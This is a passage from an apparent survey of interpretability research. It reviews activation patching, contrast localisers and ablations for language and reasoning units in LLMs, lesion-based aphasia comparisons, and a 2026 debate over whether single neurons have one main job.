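Directions trained for patching can succeed through a route the model does not normally use, as the subspace illusion in work on facts showed. That is unlikely here because Feucht and colleagues trained the directions on each task separately before moving states between tasks, and because they used probes trained only on addition to steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours.

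Their patch moved the sum, however, whereas the stress test tried to move the choice of operation. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) copied the residual stream over the whole question from one word problem to another. The effect was concentrated in a band of layers ending at layer 36 when the two problems used the same numbers but needed different operations, and it appeared only at layer 40 when they needed the same operations on different numbers. An operation therefore exists in a form that the model can use in another prompt. But a patch over the whole question copies everything the model has worked out about it, so this result locates a stage of the computation but not the component that carries it.

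Whether a single head should pass the test depends on how it contributes to the answer. In the time example, the target prompt still contains the word "before", which every other head can still use. If the patched head supplies part of the evidence for adding and other heads supply the rest, moving it should shift the answer by that share. The stress test would count a shift that exceeded the controls as influence even if the top answer stayed the same, so it is a fair test of this kind of head. But if later layers respond only when several heads give the same signal, as in the AND column of the toy network, moving one head does nothing, although each is essential. The lack of effect from moving L0.H5 in Llama is therefore compatible with a head that carries no operation and with one that carries it jointly with others. Moving small groups, as the stress test did for the two prompt-side comparison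 heads in Llama, helps only if the group includes every head needed.

Patching combines one head's activation from one prompt with everything else from another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that such combinations often fall outside the states the model produces on its own. If natural states fill a circle of radius 1, for example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The paper found such departures with three common intervention methods. They can be harmless, when they don't affect later layers, or they can activate pathways that ordinary inputs do not. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) built test cases for the second possibility by adding such pathways to a pretrained model without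 changing its behaviour on benchmark prompts. A patch can therefore fail even though the head carries the operation, or succeed for a reason unrelated to what the head normally does.

Transfer is therefore a fair test of the claim that a head holds a reusable signal for an operation, because that claim predicts what will happen in another prompt. The claim that a head helps Llama handle digit questions doesn't need to pass this test, and ablation and repair already support it. The stress test still lacks a positive control, which would be an attention head in a full-size model that switches an operation stated in the prompt when that head alone is moved. With such a control, finding no effect from moving the other heads would be much more informative.

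## Language and reasoning units found with brain-imaging contrasts

Researchers found the heads for sums, dates and times by comparing narrow families of questions. A much broader claim is that a model has one set of units for language and other sets for reasoning about numbers, objects or people. Neuroscientists have made similar claims about the brain since the nineteenth century, and several groups have applied neuroscientific methods to language models.

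### Contrasts, lesions and double dissociations

To find the brain areas that handle language, researchers usually scan volunteers while they read sentences and strings of made-up words such as "pront" and "blay". Both require reading, so visual areas respond similarly to them. The areas that respond more strongly to the sentences make up that person's language network. Researchers call this procedure a functional localiser because it defines an area by its response rather than its location. In most people, the language network occupies frontal and temporal areas of the left hemisphere and responds much less to music or arithmetic.

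A scan shows only which brain areas are active, so neurologists study lesions, mostly from strokes, to find out which areas a task requires. Damage to the language areas causes aphasia, which impairs speaking or understanding language. Many people with aphasia can still do arithmetic, reason, and work out what someone else believes.

A patient who fails a grammar test but passes an arithmetic test does not by itself show that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. Grammar may be more fragile, so that damage anywhere would affect it first. A second patient who fails at arithmetic but keeps grammar rules this out, because grammar cannot be both more and less fragile than arithmetic. Neuropsychologists call this pair of cases a double dissociation. In a model, the equivalent is that removing the grammar units damages grammar and spares arithmetic, while removing the arithmetic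 units does the reverse.

Even a double dissociation does not prove that two abilities have separate mechanisms. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1993 study by Plaut and Shallice in which graded damage to a small neural network with no separate modules produced opposite deficits.

### The contrast localiser for language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, turned the scanner procedure into an algorithm:

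1. Give the model 240 sentences of 12 words each and 240 strings of 12 non-words.
2. Record the residual stream after every layer at the last token. Each entry of the stream at each layer counts as one unit, so Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 entries, has 131,072 units.
3. For each unit, compare the two sets of activations with Welch's t-test.
4. Keep the 1 per cent of units with the highest t-values, which is 1,310 units in Llama 3 8B.
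5. Set these units to zero and measure how far the model's scores fall.
6. Do the same with equally many units drawn at random from the rest, and compare the losses.

The statistic in step 3 is

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_S - \bar{x}_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/n_S + s_N^2/n_N}}$$

where $\bar{x}$, $s$ and $n$ are the mean, standard deviation and number of activations for sentences ($S$) and non-words ($N$). If a unit averages 2.0 on sentences and 1.5 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 1 on both, its t-value is 0.5 divided by the square root of 2/240, or about 5.5. A unit with the same gap and a standard deviation of 10 scores only 0.55. The t-value therefore rewards a reliable difference and not just a large one.

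Step 4 selects 1 per cent of the units in any model, even one with no specialised units, so the evidence for specialisation has to come from steps 5 and 6.

### Language units in every model, reasoning units in a few

AlKhamissi and colleagues found units that responded preferentially to sentences in 18 models and ablated them in ten, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Intact models completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Mistral 7B repeated the word "fool" after losing its top 1 per cent of language units, but still completed the sentence correctly after losing as many random units. Across three sets of language tests, removing 0.125 per cent of units caused a large drop in performance (0.8 standard deviations), compared with 0.1 for random units. The units also responded to new material much as the human language network does. Their activity was highest for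 sentences and lowest for scrambled non-words, and it was lower for equations and computer code than for sentences.

However, removing the language units caused much broader damage than aphasia does. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that a model without these units cannot understand the question, so it fails every task given in words, whereas the patients who inspired the method can still do arithmetic. One half of a double dissociation is therefore missing, and the result fits the description "units the model needs in order to work" as well as it fits "language network".

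They also borrowed localisers for two other brain systems. The multiple demand network becomes more active as mental tasks get harder, and its localiser contrasted hard sums with easy ones. The theory of mind network supports reasoning about other people's thoughts, and its localiser contrasted ten stories in which a character holds a false belief with ten in which a photograph, map or sign is out of date. For both, the researchers averaged activations over all the tokens in the text instead of using only the last token's. They then ablated the top 1 per cent of units in ten instruction-tuned models and tested them on maths problems and questions about stories. Only three models showed the expected pattern for reasoning and four for social inference.

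Ten stories of each kind are enough to locate the network in a human brain, but they are a weak test for 131,072 units. If no unit in Llama 3 8B distinguished the two kinds of story, about 1,310 units would pass a one-sided test at the 1 per cent level by chance, which is the number the procedure keeps. Some of the seven successes could be real, but with so few stories the localiser could easily miss a network or select units by chance.

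Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the two experiments on a larger scale, in 11 language models and five models that also take images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Besides the top 1 per cent and random units, they ablated the 1 per cent with the lowest activation on the task as a stricter control, since these units should matter least.

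Ablating the top units did significantly more damage than both controls on none of six benchmarks, three using social stories and three using mathematics. On a set of written maths problems, ablating the low-activation units did significantly more damage than ablating either the top units or the random ones. Jamaa and colleagues also found that ablating the units from the mathematics localiser reduced accuracy on all three social benchmarks more than ablating the units from the social localiser did.

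This is the opposite of a dissociation. The mathematics units may be more important to the model in general, in which case ablating them would do more damage on every task. The low-activation result is less surprising than it looks, because entries of the residual stream can be strongly negative, so a unit at the bottom of a signed ranking may still be active. Either way, the ranking did not order the units by how much the model depended on them. Component C in the toy network was a simple case of the same problem.

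### Did the ablation remove outliers?

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, offered a different explanation for the localiser's apparent success with language. Transformers contain a few outlier units with activations up to 20 times larger than those of other units in the same layer, and even rounding these values can ruin a model. If the localiser selects these outliers, setting them to zero will make the model collapse whether or not they have anything to do with language.

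The first of the objection's two parts is weaker, because a large activation does not by itself give a high t-value. Multiplying a unit's activations by 20 increases the difference between its mean responses to sentences and non-words, but it increases the spread equally, so the t-value stays the same. An outlier unit enters the top 1 per cent only if it also separates sentences from non-words reliably.

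Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested for outliers with a narrower localiser. It contrasted grammatical with ungrammatical sentences for 67 points of English grammar in seven models. They ran it separately on two halves of the sentences for each point, and between 63 and 95 per cent of the units were the same. They then took only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them ungrammatical. If the localiser mostly returned outliers, the two halves should still have produced the same units, but only about 1 per cent matched, which is the chance level.

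The second part of the objection, that outliers may explain the damage, is harder to answer. One or two outliers in a set of 1,310 units are enough to make zero ablation disastrous. A random 1 per cent of units has only a 1 in 100 chance of containing any given outlier, so the random control would nearly always miss them. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that their grammar units still mattered more than random ones when they replaced activations with averages, so zeroing does not explain the whole effect there. But the effect was modest, with accuracy falling by an average of 7.6 points, against 1.7 for random units, and it ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in a Gemma model. No comparable test rules out outliers as a cause of the collapse after ablating the sentence units.

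#### Comparing circuits instead

Hanna and colleagues looked for specialisation without a localiser. They take no position on whether the brain has a distinct language network, which some neuroscientists dispute. They start from the distinction between formal competence (getting the form of language right) and functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation). They chose five tasks of each kind. The formal tasks included making a verb agree with its subject and forming the plural of an invented word, while the functional tasks included the John and Mary task, naming capitals, and tracking which object is in which box.

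For each task and each of five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they estimated how much every connection between components contributed. They then kept the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserved at least 85 per cent of the model's performance when all the others carried activations from a corrupted prompt. They compared two circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, by the share of connections in common:

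$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

The median overlap between circuits was 0.15 for two formal tasks, 0.11 for two functional tasks, and 0.11 for a formal and a functional task. A single language network would have produced high overlap among formal tasks and almost none between formal and functional tasks. Nearly all the connections common to all tasks involved feed-forward blocks, and every circuit included all of the model's feed-forward blocks. Removing the shared connections lowered the median overlap between tasks only from 0.11 to 0.10.

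A second comparison separated formal from functional tasks more clearly. Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured how much of the model's performance it recovered. A formal circuit typically recovered 11 per cent on another formal task, and a functional circuit 14 per cent on another functional task. When circuits were run on tasks of the other type, the medians were 1 and 5 per cent. Grouping the tasks by which circuits could perform them put the formal tasks together. The division was sharper when they repeated the analysis with whole components, or single entries of the components' outputs, instead of connections. Still, 11 per cent is low, and no formal circuit comes close to being a general grammar module.

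### Choosing neurons by their effect

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, also made a comparison with brain networks, but without the activation contrast. They wrote or adapted 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They matched each domain to a brain network. Each task has pairs of problems with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". In six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they scored every feed-forward neuron by attribution patching at the last token before the answer. Unlike the localiser, this method does not count a neuron that is active but unused. For each task they kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

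They then measured overlap with the same formula as Hanna and colleagues, and ablated neurons across tasks. They took the top neurons for one task, such as addition written in words, and ran the model on a different task, such as predicting the output of a Python loop. They overwrote those neurons' activations with their values from the other version of the Python problem. The loss is the fall in accuracy on the Python task.

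| Domain (tasks) | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost on the domain's other tasks | Points lost on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning (20) | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language (8) | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning (9) | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning (9) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

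The main result is an average loss of 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. The within-domain average covers 580 pairs of tasks, and 380 of them come from formal reasoning, which has 20 tasks. Nine of those 20 tasks are arithmetic, including the same kind of sum in digits and in words. If each domain counted equally, the average within-domain loss would be about 19 points.

Tasks in the same domain share far more of their top neurons than chance predicts, although the overlap figures look small next to the losses. Two sets of 1,000 neurons with an overlap of 12.9 per cent have about 229 neurons in common, and two with an overlap of 3.0 per cent have about 58, whereas two random sets would share about one. Still, more than three-quarters of one task's top neurons are not among the other's.

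Overwriting one task's neurons can greatly reduce accuracy on another task that shares few of them, for several reasons. The overlap measure counts every neuron equally, but the shared ones may be among the most influential. A neuron can also matter to the second task but fall just below the cut-off for its list. The replacement values come from a problem with a different answer, so they push the model towards that answer as well as removing information. Han and colleagues also tried replacing the values with averages and zeros in one model, and accuracy fell much less but in the same pattern.

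Unlike the localiser experiments, these results include a double dissociation. Ablating language neurons lowered performance by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by 0.5 on tasks in other domains, while ablating other domains' neurons lowered performance on the language tasks by 0.4. For example, Han and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 32B how a rubber band changes when left in a hot car. The model gave correct physics in faulty grammar without its language neurons, and wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions when its physical-reasoning neurons were ablated instead.

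The model could still understand questions without its language neurons because they are a different kind of unit from those AlKhamissi and colleagues found. Contrasting sentences with non-words picks out units that respond to meaningful text, whereas contrasting "the key" with "the keys" cancels out those responses and leaves the neurons that determine a grammatical choice. Most of these would be better called "grammar neurons", since five of the eight language tasks concern agreement and a sixth concerns singular and plural forms. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different kinds of agreement share units, while the members of several other grammatical categories share few or none with each other. The language domain in the table may therefore be largely an agreement domain.

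#### Could the tasks themselves create the domains?

Problems in the same domain, such as emotions or floating and sinking, share vocabulary, so Han and colleagues used GPT-2 small as a baseline to check whether shared wording could produce the same pattern. The model did well on the language tasks, getting both versions of a problem right 77 per cent of the time. On the three kinds of reasoning it got both right only 3 to 9 per cent of the time, below the 25 per cent expected by chance, because it tended to give the same answer to both versions. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap across them, but the difference was much less consistent than in the large models and nearly disappeared when the language tasks were excluded.

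So the method does not automatically produce four domains from these prompts. But GPT-2 small barely distinguishes the two versions of a reasoning problem, so its scores on those tasks are mostly noise and give little evidence about whether a capable model's neurons follow the topic or the reasoning. As a more direct check, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by neuron overlap and scored the match with their four domains on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neuron overlap scored 0.78, while grouping the prompts by similarity of meaning, as judged by a sentence-comparison model, scored 0.39. In a regression, domain still predicted overlap after controlling for similarity of meaning, but its coefficient was 0.14 with that comparison model, against 0.38 to 0.47 with cruder measures of similarity, so some of the overlap does go with subject matter.

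The choice of token position may also matter, because Han and colleagues scored neurons at the last token before the answer, where the model prepares its output. All nine arithmetic tasks have numerical answers, so some of the neurons they share may help write numbers rather than calculate. The function vectors of Opiełka and colleagues similarly mixed the task with the answer format.

Social reasoning is the weakest case. Its neurons overlap more with one another than with those of other domains, but the ablation results are not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and p = 0.146). Removing social neurons lowered scores by 7.9 points on other social tasks and 2.0 points elsewhere, while removing other domains' neurons lowered scores on the social tasks by 3.7 points. With only nine tasks, this could be a real but modest specialisation, or the tasks, which cover emotions,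 roles and norms, may have little in common. The result is still better than that of the localisers, whose social units mattered less for social tasks than their mathematical units did in Jamaa and colleagues' tests.

Han and colleagues conclude that models develop the same modular organisation as the brain. The match is partly assumed, because they assigned tasks to brain networks based on general descriptions of those networks, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested many of the tasks in a scanner.

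### Do the two circuit studies conflict?

Hanna and colleagues found no single set of components for grammar, while Han and colleagues found domains that separate cleanly. The two groups' methods differ in nearly every respect.

| | Hanna and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five base models, 2 to 8 billion parameters | Six instruction-tuned models, 24 to 123 billion |
| Tasks | Five formal, five functional | 46 in four domains |
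| Main unit | Connections between heads and feed-forward blocks | Neurons inside feed-forward blocks |
| Units kept per task | Enough for 85% of performance, such as 0.7% of connections for verb agreement and 3% for coloured objects | Top 0.1% |
| Test of function | Keep the circuit, corrupt everything else | Overwrite the neurons, keep everything else |

The threshold accounts for much of the disagreement about overlap. When Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with larger sets of neurons, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across domains fell from 5.4 for the top 0.05 per cent to 2.1 for the top 1 per cent and 1.4 for the top 5 per cent (14.1 against 10.2 per cent). Hanna and colleagues also found a ratio of 1.4, with formal-formal overlap of 0.15 and formal-functional overlap of 0.11. A circuit that has to preserve 85 per cent of performance must include components that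 many tasks use, which dilute any difference between domains, while the top 0.1 per cent leaves those components out.

The unit of analysis also matters. Every feed-forward block can be in every circuit even if different tasks use different neurons within it, and Han and colleagues found this pattern in the middle and late layers. Hanna and colleagues also ran a neuron-level analysis, but they defined neurons as the entries of each component's output vector, not the hidden neurons inside the feed-forward blocks.

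Their tests of function are easier to reconcile. Keeping only a circuit tests whether it is sufficient for a task, while overwriting neurons tests whether they are necessary. If a task needs several parts together, as in the AND case of the toy network, a small shared part can be necessary but far from sufficient. Tasks in one domain can therefore show both a loss of 25.9 points and a recovery of 11 per cent. Both tests also separate grammar from the other tasks.

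The effect of model size is harder to assess because neither group studied the other's range. In Han and colleagues' results, the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap shows no sign of a trend from 24 billion parameters upward. It is 3.5 at 24 billion, 4.8 and 5.9 at 32 billion, 3.5 at 70 billion and 4.3 at 123 billion. Specialisation might still increase between 8 and 24 billion, and running Han and colleagues' procedure on the smaller models would show whether it does.

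On the whole, the two sets of results support modest specialisation. The few neurons with the largest effects on an answer differ between domains, and the larger set of components a task needs is mostly either shared or specific to that task.

### Giving damaged models an aphasia test

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took the comparison with stroke patients more literally in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, damaging a model to mimic two classic language disorders. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and in broken grammar but understand fairly well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. The researchers trained copies of a model on transcripts from each group, ranked the model's parts by how much they contributed to this training, and disabled the top-ranked parts in the original model.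 Scores on the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test, fell more systematically than after random damage of the same size. The effects were more localised in a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each feed-forward block into 64 experts and uses eight of them per token.

The battery's overall score, the Aphasia Quotient, measures severity, so a drop in it is limited evidence of a particular syndrome. The researchers also had to leave out the items that need pictures or a clinician. The ranking identifies parts that change when a model learns to imitate patients, but losing those parts would not necessarily produce the patients' symptoms.

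Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, tried to link damage in a model to damage in the brain. Their method has four steps:

1. From patients' records, fit a regression that predicts how much damage each of 24 brain regions has from the kinds of errors the patient makes. They had 214 patients for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion.
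2. Add random noise to the weights of one layer of a 13-billion-parameter model that accepts images, give it the same tests, and count its errors of each kind.
3. Put the model's error counts into the regression to get a predicted brain lesion.
4. Find the five patients with the most similar errors, average their real lesions, and compare the result with the prediction.

The prediction resembled these patients' lesions more than those of five random patients in 67 per cent of the damaged models for picture naming and 68 per cent for sentence completion, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. The gains were small, with the correlation between predicted and real lesions rising by a median of 0.07 for naming and 0.08 for sentence completion.

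The model contributes only a list of error rates to this comparison. The regression and the matched lesions both come from the same patients' data. A list of error rates typed in by hand would probably pass the test too, provided that it resembled some patients' errors. The result therefore shows that error patterns carry information about where a person's brain damage is, but not that the damaged layer corresponds to any brain region, because the comparison does not use the location of the damage in the model. The same applies to the finding that models with many errors of meaning had predicted lesions in the brain's ventral stream, and models with many errors of sound had them in the dorsal stream. The regression had already learned both associations from the patients.

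Comparing the errors directly is more informative. Fridriksson and colleagues found that damaged models made sound errors much less often than patients. They suggest this is because a language model picks whole tokens instead of assembling words from sounds. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that particular kinds of damage could reproduce the complete error profiles of individual stroke survivors without further training. The exception was formal paraphasias, real words substituted for similar-sounding ones, which were again much too rare. A match to one patient is also weaker evidence if the experimenter can search many kinds of damage, since a large enough search may find a good match by chance.

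Roll and colleagues aimed to measure differences as well as similarities. In five models with about a billion parameters each, they zeroed parts of one weight matrix in one layer at a time. They scored the output with *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (2025), a test designed for systems that produce only text, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mark each response for 21 symptoms. They also used this method to score 6,000 samples from a database of speech by people with and without aphasia.

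| Symptom | Human samples | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently. In a smaller set of texts marked by speech-language experts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the human texts, but only three in the models' texts. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted the template of a classical syndrome, and none of the 255 model texts did. Some lesions produced symptoms closer to one kind of aphasia than to another, which agrees with Wang, Zheng and colleagues, but the differences were much larger than the resemblances. Part of the gap comes from having the models always choose the most probable token, which encourages loops. When Roll and colleagues added some randomness to the choice,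 the pattern of co-occurring symptoms changed.

The scores were more useful for comparing parts of the models. Damage to feed-forward matrices led to more vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while damage to attention matrices affected fluency and word forms more. The difference was small, 3.7 percentage points across all symptoms, but it appeared in all three model families and with a second scoring model. Grammatical and semantic symptoms were most common after damage to early layers, and fluency problems were most common after damage around 60 per cent of the way through the network. Damage beyond about 70 per cent had almost no effect. At 7 billion parameters, zeroing a matrix in a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and the difference between feed-forward and attention damage reappeared only when Roll and colleagues damaged several layers together.

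## Whether single neurons have one main job

Zeroing a weight matrix affects thousands of neurons at once, and each set of neurons that Han and colleagues linked to language or reasoning contained more than a thousand. Experiments on that scale cannot show what any one neuron does. For several years most interpretability researchers doubted that asking what a single neuron does would give a useful answer, because a typical neuron seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image model.

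### The cat-and-car neuron

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, fired for the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues presented it in 2020 as a textbook polysemantic neuron. The usual reading, given in AISafety.info's explainer *what are polysemantic neurons*, is that cats and cars share no underlying feature and the neuron came to respond to both by chance.

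The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition. On this account, a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so each neuron stores several concepts that seldom occur together. A later layer can still distinguish them using the activity of other neurons. If 4e:55 fires along with a fur neuron, the image shows a cat, and if it fires along with a wheel neuron, the image shows a car. Since many different groupings would work almost equally well, knowing which concepts share a neuron would reveal very little about the network. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders to recover the separate concepts.

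In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew the interpretation he had helped establish. He thinks 4e:55 responds to V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

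The neuron's responses to the pool table and the train are better evidence that it detects V shapes than its responses to the cat and the car. A neuron that had merely learned cats and cars as two unrelated concepts would have no reason to respond to a pool table or a train, but a V detector should. "V detector" may still be an incomplete description, since AISafety.info lists cat legs among the things that activate the neuron, and legs are not obviously V-shaped. Head Topics also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V as their shared feature. Cammarata found more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can take.

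Cammarata also reinterprets the only circuit that the 2020 work offered as an example of superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and the researchers assumed that later neurons would read the car back out of the combination. The combination stores the car feature only if something retrieves it, and Cammarata finds that no later neuron reads the combination. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. His finding removes a well-known piece of evidence for superposition, but one circuit can't rule out superposition elsewhere.

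### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata suggests instead that neurons grow by branching. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy". During training it also began to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated, but each step follows from the one before.

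Both accounts allow a neuron to respond to a mixed list of things, but they disagree about why the items are together. Under superposition, the network groups concepts because they do not interfere, while under recursive generalisation it groups them because they are related in some way it can use. The blogger thezvi quotes another of Cammarata's examples, a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali both led back to "pr".

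The explanations also differ in what they imply for smaller networks. If neurons respond to unrelated things because there are too few neurons, a smaller network should have more neurons that do this. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that they were interpretable at every size. In the small networks, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

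The architectural improvements provide a second test. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were interpretable. After changes meant to help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data, Cammarata found 99 to 100 per cent of them easily interpretable. A shortage of neurons cannot explain why the original layer was uninterpretable if the same number later proved sufficient. This is the strongest argument in the essay, although Cammarata himself judged which neurons were interpretable, and an image classifier has far less to represent than a language model.

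### What the audits counted

The evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the model's neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

A pole is one side of a neuron's range, positive or negative. In Qwen and most other recent models, each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream $x$ and multiplies them:

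$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for strongly positive ones, so the first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor can make the activation $a$ positive or negative. The neuron adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions.

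Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately is reasonable, since they can respond to different inputs and have opposite effects. But a neuron with a different job at each pole counts as two clean poles, so the 90 per cent figure is not the share of neurons with a single job.

Cammarata says that the figures depend on where the auditor sets the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines, and one for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats. Counting these weak activations adds related jobs. The audit can also make related firings look unrelated, because the tool looked only at the text before each firing. It listed unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron, but Cammarata found that many were places where "boat" was the next word. In smaller samples that he examined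 more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

#### The two figures for GPT-2 XL

News reports compared Cammarata's result for GPT-2 XL with one from 2023, when an automated project he started at OpenAI interpreted 1.7 per cent of the model's 307,200 neurons. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so the sample is large enough for this estimate.

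The two figures measure different things, so, as thezvi notes, the change between them is not a like-for-like jump in interpretability. The 2023 project had a language model write an explanation of each neuron from text on which it fired, then scored the explanation by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activity. The 1.7 per cent is the share that did well enough by what Cammarata calls the project's most generous measure. A neuron could fail because it had several meanings, because it had one meaning that the explaining model missed, or because the explanation was correct but too vague to predict how strongly it would fire. The 2026 figure is based on whether a neuron has one main meaning, and a neuron can meet that test even if its weaker activity is hard to predict.

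Some of the increase must still come from better tools, because the model did not change. To measure how much, someone would have to score the new explanations with the 2023 method or put the 2023 explanations through the new audit.

#### How loose is "one job"?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks its standard for saying a neuron has a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

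The "diy" neuron, which responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself", doesn't have one main job if that means a single concept a person could state before seeing the examples. It does if a chain of associations between its meanings is enough, but many arbitrary lists might also meet that standard. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* argues for Cammarata's view with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin. The list looks random, but Italy makes or grows all of them. The example also illustrates Nanda's worry, because a determined observer can find something in common among almost any five things.

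Two checks can separate a real connection from an invented one, and they are more informative than the 90 per cent figure. The first is whether the connection predicts what the neuron responds to. An "Italian products" neuron should respond to Parmesan but not to German cars, just as a V detector should respond to a pool table. The second is whether the neuron's history fits recursive generalisation, under which the branches appeared one after another. Saved training checkpoints can confirm the order, and Cammarata says the pattern holds wherever he has watched neurons grow.

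The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Cammarata would treat a neuron's two or three meanings as a group, and he thinks the reason they go together matters more than how many there are. An auditor who counts meanings strictly could accept all of his observations and still find a much lower percentage of neurons with one main job. The same problem arose with attention heads, where merging or splitting the categories changed how many heads seemed to have a single role.

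### Firing and effect

A label such as "*Titanic* neuron" describes when a neuron fires. The neuron's role is the effect its firing has on the rest of the network, which only an intervention can show, as with component C in the toy network. The Qwen3-32B audit sorts poles by the text on which they fire, so it does not establish that the model uses a neuron for the thing that activates it.

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), does include interventions, but it uses a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its results do not check the audit directly. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses the experts for each token. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues described each neuron by the neurons that drive it and the later neurons that use its output, and grouped its strong firings into "modes", each with its own computational function. Most neurons had only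 one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal importance.

Some neurons had more than one job. One mostly concerns Colorado but has a rare mode for "Tornado". An observer could count this as a second job, or as related to the first because the words look alike and Colorado has tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more cautious position than the essay's title suggests.

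They then tested whether short descriptions, written by AI agents, could predict what the neurons do. Three of the results were:

- Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since it will rarely mention the *Titanic* or anything like it.
- When the researchers ablated a neuron and wrote in the activations that the judge expected from the description, they recovered 73 per cent of the damage that could be recovered. The test covered strong activations only.
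- The descriptions were good enough to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The second test comes closest to showing a role by intervention. It resembles the copy-suppression filter that McDougall and colleagues built for head 10.7, but their score also covered the head's weak activity.

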